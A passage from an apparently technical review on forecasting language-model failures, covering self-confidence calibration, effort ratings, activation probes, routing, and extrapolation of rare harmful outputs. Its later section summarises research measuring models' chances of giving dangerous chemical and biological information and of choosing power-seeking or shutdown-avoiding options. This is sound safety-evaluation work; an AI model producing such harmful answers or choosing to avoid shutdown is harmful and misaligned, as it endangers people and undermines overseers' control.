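Researchers can correct overconfidence if they have some results to learn from. For GPT-5.2-Codex, fitting a logistic curve from the later forecasts to the outcomes cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts. Their AUROC is still 0.58, so they are hardly more informative than the average success rate.

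All three models had a lower AUROC when forecasting after seeing the finished repair than before the attempt, but with only 100 problems the differences could be chance. (The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75.) Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast from 61% to 47% and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though this gain was not statistically significant either. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

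In Kaddour and colleagues' study, forecasts made partway through an attempt changed a great deal without becoming more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell about as much for attempts that eventually succeeded as for those that failed, and AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite drift on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. They asked the working model for its own forecasts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent. The drift seems to depend on how researchers ask, but neither study found that forecasts reliably improve during an attempt. Only four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models ranked problems significantly better at the end than after their first step.

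Studies of such forecasts can also overstate an agent's foresight. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a pooled score partly reflects item difficulty and the number of steps taken. If long attempts usually fail, an agent that lowers its forecast at every step will get a good pooled AUROC without recognising any mistakes.

Overconfidence persists in more recent models. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their own success rates with their actual results on two benchmarks of command-line work. On the easier one, forecasts were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. On the harder one, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

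### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking a model about something other than its confidence might be more useful for predicting failure. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence*) had 12 models attempt items from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other dimensions. Three of the six concern competence (effort, ability and understanding), and the other three are closer to emotions (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals).

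Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure best. On average, the best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did, depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the tasks. This overstates the gain a user could expect, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. The emotional ratings added little.

Models seem to use more of the scale when they rate effort. They gave the maximum confidence of 10 in 37.3% of cases, but the minimum effort of 1 in only 6.0%. Tied ratings can't separate successes from failures, so the wider spread may explain much of effort's advantage. The most predictive rating also depended on the type of task. On tasks that involve recalling facts, the AUROC was 0.86 for ability, 0.83 for confidence and 0.68 for effort. On tasks that involve carrying out a procedure, such as programming, it was 0.77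 for effort and 0.68 for confidence.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then tested whether these ratings predict anything beyond the general difficulty of the item. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, rated how easy each item would be for a language model and for a college graduate. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these outside ratings, added one self-rating, and measured the improvement by McFadden's pseudo-R². This is

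1 − (log-likelihood of the forecasts) / (log-likelihood of always forecasting the average),

so it is 0 for a forecast that uses only the average and 1 for a perfect one. For comparison, they also measured how much each self-rating added to the lengths of the question and answer.

| Self-rating | Added to lengths, standard tasks | Added to outside ratings, standard tasks | Added to lengths, hard tasks | Added to outside ratings, hard tasks |
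|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.010 |

The paper concludes that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value. Many of the gains are statistically significant, but they are very small. For a model that solves half its items, a gain of 0.01 raises the typical probability given to the actual result by about 0.7%, compared with about 6% for a gain of 0.088. Another model that saw only the item could therefore predict most of what the self-ratings predicted. Combining the self-ratings with the outside ratings was barely better than using the outside ratings alone.

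The 12 models also ranked the tasks by effort in similar orders, with an agreement of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. We would expect this if effort ratings mostly track general difficulty. But larger models gave the same tasks lower effort ratings, so the ratings depend partly on the model.

### Probes and reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared human and model difficulty on AMC competition problems by training one linear probe to predict difficulty for students and another to predict a model's expected success rate. They estimated that rate from 50 attempts per problem for small models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. They then tested both probes on 2,975 other problems.

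The probes' estimates of human difficulty had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the real values, while their estimates of the models' own success rates reached only 0.40 to 0.64. The success-rate estimates still predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the true human difficulty did at every level of reasoning effort.

The correlation for GPT-OSS-20B's success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the paper concludes that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from activations. Part of this fall may occur because the model solves more problems at high effort. If the model either always solved or always failed each problem, even a perfect ranking would have a rank correlation of only √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share solved, because so many problems would tie. Majority votes among the model's five answers were right on 60% of the problems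 at low effort and 84% at high effort. Using these shares as p gives maximum correlations of 0.85 and 0.64.

AUROC does not have this limit. The next table shows how well linear probes predicted whether the majority vote would be right.

| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
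| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The paper's main result is a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME. About four fifths of that fall comes from AIME, where the model failed only two of the 30 problems at high effort, too few for a reliable AUROC. The larger sets show a real drop on AMC and GSM8K but none on MATH.

The same two failures undermine the finding that a small neural network, used in place of the linear probe, recovers much of the accuracy lost at high effort. The network averaged 0.76, but it beat the linear probe only on AIME and was no better on the three larger sets.

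Probes should also be compared with strong baselines. On MATH at high effort, a classifier using only weighted word counts from the question reached 0.78, while the probe reached 0.86. On programming problems, word counts slightly outperformed the probe for one DeepSeek reasoning model, 0.83 to 0.81. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe and 0.66 for prompt length. Prompt length is a weak baseline, so the gap is little evidence of how much a probe adds to a good predictor that reads the question.

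### Probes on new tasks

Probes work on some new tasks, as long as these resemble the tasks they were trained on. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH and applied them to the easier problems of GSM8K, AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 in six of seven cases and close to chance in the other. For GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on GSM8K and applied to MATH did worse, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.66, perhaps because school arithmetic covers too narrow a range of difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether probes trained on mathematics work on programming.

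Cencerrado and colleagues tried a larger change, training probes for six models on trivia questions and testing them on other subjects. They compared the probes with the models' stated confidence and with assessors that used only an embedding of the question. On new trivia questions, the best embedding assessor was slightly better than the probe. The probe's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 10 to 22 points on questions about the birth years of notable people and by 5 to 18 points on questions about which country a city is in. No method worked on GSM8K.

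This is good evidence that a probe can learn something about factual recall that applies beyond its training questions, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on trivia can predict errors in calculations.

### Whether the model has inside knowledge

A probe can succeed even if the model has no special access to its own abilities, because the activations also contain information about the question, and another model's activations might work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size. They predicted each model's results from its own activations, from the other two models' activations and from an embedding model.

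On the full test sets, the outside activations did about as well as the model's own in mathematics, and for two of the three models on factual questions. The researchers suspected this was because the models mostly passed and failed the same items, with about 80% agreement on factual questions, so they repeated the comparison on items where one model succeeded and the other failed. On those items, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics.

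The second test puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe that perfectly predicted the other model's results would be right on 80% of all the factual items but wrong on every item in this subset. Some of the 5% may come from this disadvantage. Even if none of it does, the result suggests that a model's own activations add little to forecasts over a whole benchmark.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by training language models to judge answers. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct more accurately than Llama3-70B did, so using a stronger judge mattered more than having the model judge its own answers.

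These results seem to conflict with the advantage that Cencerrado and colleagues found on new subjects. But the outside predictors in Cencerrado and colleagues' study used embeddings rather than another language model's activations, and Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset. Training probes on another model's activations and testing them on new subjects would show whether the information that carries over is specific to the model's own activations.

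### From a warning to a reason

A low probe score indicates that a model may answer a question incorrectly, but it doesn't explain why. The score combines thousands of numbers, none of which has a label such as "unfamiliar city". Cencerrado and colleagues found that models tended to reply "I don't know" to questions with low scores, which suggests that the probe measures something like confidence. But a model can be confident and wrong. Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's internal state looks the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one.

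Self-ratings are easier to read but not much more specific. "This took a lot of effort" doesn't tell a developer what to change.

Agents that write out their reasons can be more helpful. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, a repair was supposed to make a library program return a new identifier in its search results. An ordinary reviewing agent gave the repair an 85% chance of being correct. An agent instructed to find bugs gave it 25% and pointed out that another function would leave the identifier out of the output. The repair failed, and a developer could check whether this was the reason by changing that function and rerunning the tests.

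Unless it has been checked, a model's stated reason for an answer may not be the real one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that the explanations contain information about the model on average, but any particular one can still be wrong.

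## Using forecasts to withhold, route and estimate rare failures

A user who has a forecast for an item can decide whether to give the item to the system or withhold it, for example by passing it to a person. Suppose a success is worth B, a failure costs C, and withholding is worth nothing. If the system succeeds with probability p, using it has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when

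p > C / (B + C).

If a success is worth $10 (B) and a failure costs $40 (C), the system is worth using only on items where its chance of success is above 80%. If a person could do the item instead for a net value of h, the threshold rises to (C + h) / (B + C), which is 84% when h is $2.

Suppose 1,000 items fall into three groups, and two assessors rank the groups in the same order. They have the same AUROC, but the second is overconfident.

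| Items | True success rate | Calibrated forecast | Overconfident forecast | Value of using the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | 95% | 99% | $3,000 |
| 300 | 70% | 70% | 85% | −$1,500 |
| 300 | 40% | 40% | 60% | −$6,000 |

With the calibrated assessor, the user accepts only the first group and gains $3,000. With the overconfident one, the user also accepts the second group and gains only $1,500. Using the system on everything would lose $4,500. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an assessor that forecast the average, 71%, for every item would be calibrated, but the user would withhold everything and gain nothing.

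The cost of a failure determines how accurate the forecasts must be. If a failure costs $5, the threshold is 33%, so all three groups qualify and the user doesn't need an assessor. If it costs $490, the threshold is 98%. The calibrated forecasts then lead the user to withhold everything, but the forecast of 99%, which is four percentage points too high, leads the user to accept the first group and lose $6,000.

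### Scoring a model and its assessor together

PredictaBoard measures what share of items a user can accept at a given error tolerance. The user rejects the items with the lowest forecast chance of success first, until the system's accuracy on the rest meets that tolerance. The share of items that remain is the *predictably valid region*, or PVR. A 0.8 PVR of 60% means the user can accept 60% of the items, and the system gets at least 80% of those right.

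A weaker model can have a larger PVR than a stronger one. Suppose model A solves 60% of items and model B solves 80%. A's assessor can split the items into one half where A succeeds 96% of the time and another where it succeeds 24%. B's assessor can't separate B's items at all, so any selection has an expected accuracy of 80%. If the user requires an average accuracy of at least 90% on the accepted items, they can accept about 55% of the items with A and none with B.

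Measured in money, A is also the better model only if the user can withhold items. If a success is worth $10 and a failure costs $90, using A on the better half of 1,000 items gains $3,000, while B's chance of success never reaches the 90% needed to break even. If the user had to give the model all 1,000 items, A would lose $30,000 and B would lose $10,000.

In Pacchiardi and colleagues' experiments, the best pairs of model and assessor consistently included models with high average accuracy. Greater predictability did not usually make up for lower accuracy, perhaps because most of the assessors were close to guessing. According to the PredictaBoard website, the top pairs did well on new MMLU-Pro items when the minimum accuracy was set at 0.8, but the PVR dropped significantly at 0.9 and above. The pairs' ranking also changed with the threshold.

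A rough calculation shows why the share of items a user can accept drops so steeply as the required accuracy rises. If a model solves 80% of items, the assessor has an AUROC of 0.7 (about the best in PredictaBoard), and its scores for successes and failures follow normal distributions of equal width, the user can accept every item at a minimum accuracy of 80%, about 42% at 90%, and only 8% at 95%.

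On BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors had not trained on, PVRs were lower and different pairs ranked highest. The ranking changed partly because Pacchiardi and colleagues had no BIG-Bench Hard results for GPT-4o. But the lower PVRs mean that a user who chose a pair based on familiar items could accept fewer new items at the same tolerance.

A large PVR does not guarantee a large gain. In the earlier example with three groups, a user who accepts as many items as possible at 80% accuracy takes the first two groups and 75 items from the third. If a failure costs four times what a success is worth, a batch with 80% accuracy only breaks even. The withholding rule accepts only the first group and gains $3,000, because it applies the 80% threshold to each item rather than to the average. PVR depends only on the order of the forecasts, so both assessors in that example would have the same PVR.

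### Choosing between models

A user with access to several models can forecast each one's success on an item and send the item to the model with the best combination of forecast and price. This is called routing, and it can save money if a cheap model can handle most items.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, built a router from multidimensional item response theory. It calculates an item's difficulty b and a list of 25 weights a from an embedding of its text. It calculates a model's 25 abilities θ from an embedding of a short description, which includes the model's developer and release date. The forecast is p = σ(a·θ − b), and the router chooses the model with the highest score,

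αp − (1 − α) × price.

The price is 1 for GPT-4o, the most expensive of the 20 models, and 0.028 for DeepSeek-Chat. If α is 0.8 and the forecasts are 90% for GPT-4o and 80% for DeepSeek-Chat, the scores are 0.52 and 0.63, so the item goes to DeepSeek-Chat. GPT-4o's forecast would have to be at least 24 points higher than DeepSeek-Chat's for the item to go to GPT-4o.

Song and colleagues trained the router on eight datasets and tested it on new items from those datasets and on four other datasets. These are the results for α = 0.8.

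| Method | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Cost | Accuracy, new datasets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B for every item | 48.7% | $0.31 | 59.8% | $0.11 |
| GPT-4o for every item | 77.5% | $12.93 | 84.9% | $5.30 |
| An earlier predictive router | 80.0% | $1.15 | 85.5% | $0.26 |
| IRT-Router | 80.7% | $0.42 | 87.1% | $0.14 |

The router was more accurate than GPT-4o at less than a thirtieth of the cost, and it kept most of its lead on new datasets. But those datasets were fairly similar to its training data. They included school mathematics and programming problems, and the router had trained on competition mathematics and other programming problems.

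The comparison should also have included an important baseline that uses DeepSeek-Chat for every item. DeepSeek-Chat solved 81% of the training items, about the same as the router's accuracy on the test items, and it was one of the cheapest models. The router sent 80% of the hardest items to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest to a slightly cheaper Qwen model that had solved 78% of the training items. Most of the gain over GPT-4o may therefore come from finding two good, cheap models, which is also possible using the models' average scores.

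Forecasts were much weaker for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was absent from the training data. Their AUROC was 0.62 on items from familiar datasets.

### Routers against simple baselines

Later comparisons found little difference between routing methods. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared methods including IRT-Router and found that half were within 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points of the best one, depending on the benchmark. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routers on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that several recent routers, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its average scores side by side.

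| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random for each item | 48.8 |
| The best single model for every item | 68.0 |
| The best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 73.1 |
| A model that solved the item, if there was one | 91.6 |

The best router scored four points higher than the best single model, but lower than using the best model for each dataset would have. It could therefore have achieved its gain by choosing a model for each dataset, without predicting anything about individual items within a dataset.

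The score of 91.6 overstates the room for improvement, because choosing a model after seeing the results also benefits from luck. If each of 33 models had an independent 10% chance of solving an item, at least one would solve it 97% of the time, but no router could predict which one.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 items. They compared each router with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the average cost matched the router's. Every router was less accurate than the random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 points, and only the smallest gap was within the margin of error.

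The choice of models explains much of this result. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so even good forecasts could add little. Many of the commercial routers also chose among models that cost more than equally accurate alternatives.

Routing is also a harder prediction problem than withholding, because it depends on the difference between two models' chances. Under the one-parameter IRT model, paying for a stronger model raises the chance of success by

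σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities of the stronger and weaker models and d is the item's difficulty. With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 46 points at a difficulty of 1, but only 4 points at a difficulty of −3 or 5. Both models usually pass the very easy item and usually fail the very hard one. A forecast that the cheap model will fail is therefore not enough reason to pay for the expensive one.

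Wang and colleagues also built their own router, which predicts difficulty from a language model's activations. It was no more accurate overall than the random choice. Training on ten times as much data did not improve its ranking of items within new sources, and the researchers suspect that a question's text contains too little information about its difficulty. They compared only five kinds of predictor, so a better one may exist.

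### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a system fails on 1 input in 10,000. A test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing no failures, but a million uses would produce about 100. How much those failures matter depends on their severity, which could range from a wrong answer to a trivia question to instructions for making a weapon.

A test with no failures sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of 1,000 inputs would have a 5% chance of showing no failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean result therefore can't rule out a rate that would produce 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 inputs without a failure.

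Ordinary assessors can't fill this gap. If a failure does 9,999 times as much harm as a success does good, the withholding rule requires a 99.99% chance of success. An expected calibration error of 0.01 is excellent by the usual standards, but it is a hundred times the failure rate of 0.0001 that the rule allows. An assessor trained on a response matrix with no failures also has no examples of failure to learn from.

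### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by estimating the probability of failure on each input. A single refusal of a dangerous request is recorded as a success whether the model had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of answering, though these are very different risks.

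The researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of their experiments, they chose one specific harmful answer and used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to produce it. This takes one pass through the model instead of repeated sampling.

They then examined how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of inputs grows. They convert each probability p into a score,

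ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p. Above some point, they assume that the share of inputs with a score higher than ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share) = aψ + b.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, has this straight-line form. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n inputs, they set the share to 1/n, which gives

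ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

(The paper's printed version of this formula has the wrong sign before b.)

Here is an invented case with a = −3.32 and b = −14.28.

| Number of inputs | Failure probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The probabilities are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, so the exponent halves each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. A test of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly show no failures, yet the forecast is that 100,000 inputs would include one that fails 10% of the time.

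The forecast is sensitive to the few points used to fit it. If the riskiest of the 1,000 tested inputs had a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the two test values would give about 1% for 100,000 inputs instead of 10%.

Many small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. The chance of at least one failure over n inputs is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

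If 100,000 inputs each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, this chance is 63%, although no single input is particularly dangerous.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues' method fits a line to the ten riskiest tested inputs. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the tested inputs. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

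| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten riskiest inputs | Log-normal fit to all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a set failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 tested inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting the tail is clearly better, but the forecasts are still rough. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Many forecasts can still be good when the average error is this large, and 72% of those for the riskiest input were within a factor of ten. Tail fitting underestimated this risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This makes it safer, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

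The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. Forecasts for the riskiest request were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether that request would succeed on more than half of attempts.

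The method also worked on requests that did not attempt misuse. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions for jobs such as sales and medical assistance, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. However, a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

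### When later inputs differ from the tested ones

The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 inputs to 90,000. Going from 1,000 inputs to a billion would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue, but could not check this because doing so would require far more inputs than they could run.

They also drew the tested and later inputs from the same source. Suppose 1 real request in 100,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing no example of the trick, in which case the ten riskiest inputs would give no sign of it. A million uses would include about ten such requests and five failures. People who want harmful answers also look for new tricks when the old ones fail, so the model's defences may change the mix of requests.

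Even when the assumption holds, the forecast covers later inputs as a group and does not identify which ones the model will fail on. It can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't give a user the prediction for each input that the withholding rule requires.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer samples to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single input. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for how much less likely each harmful answer is under the original. For example, if 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model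 would probably include no harmful answers.

OpenAI has worked on simulations with more realistic inputs, using prompts like those a model receives after release. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), these simulations can estimate how common a behaviour will be, but they lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.
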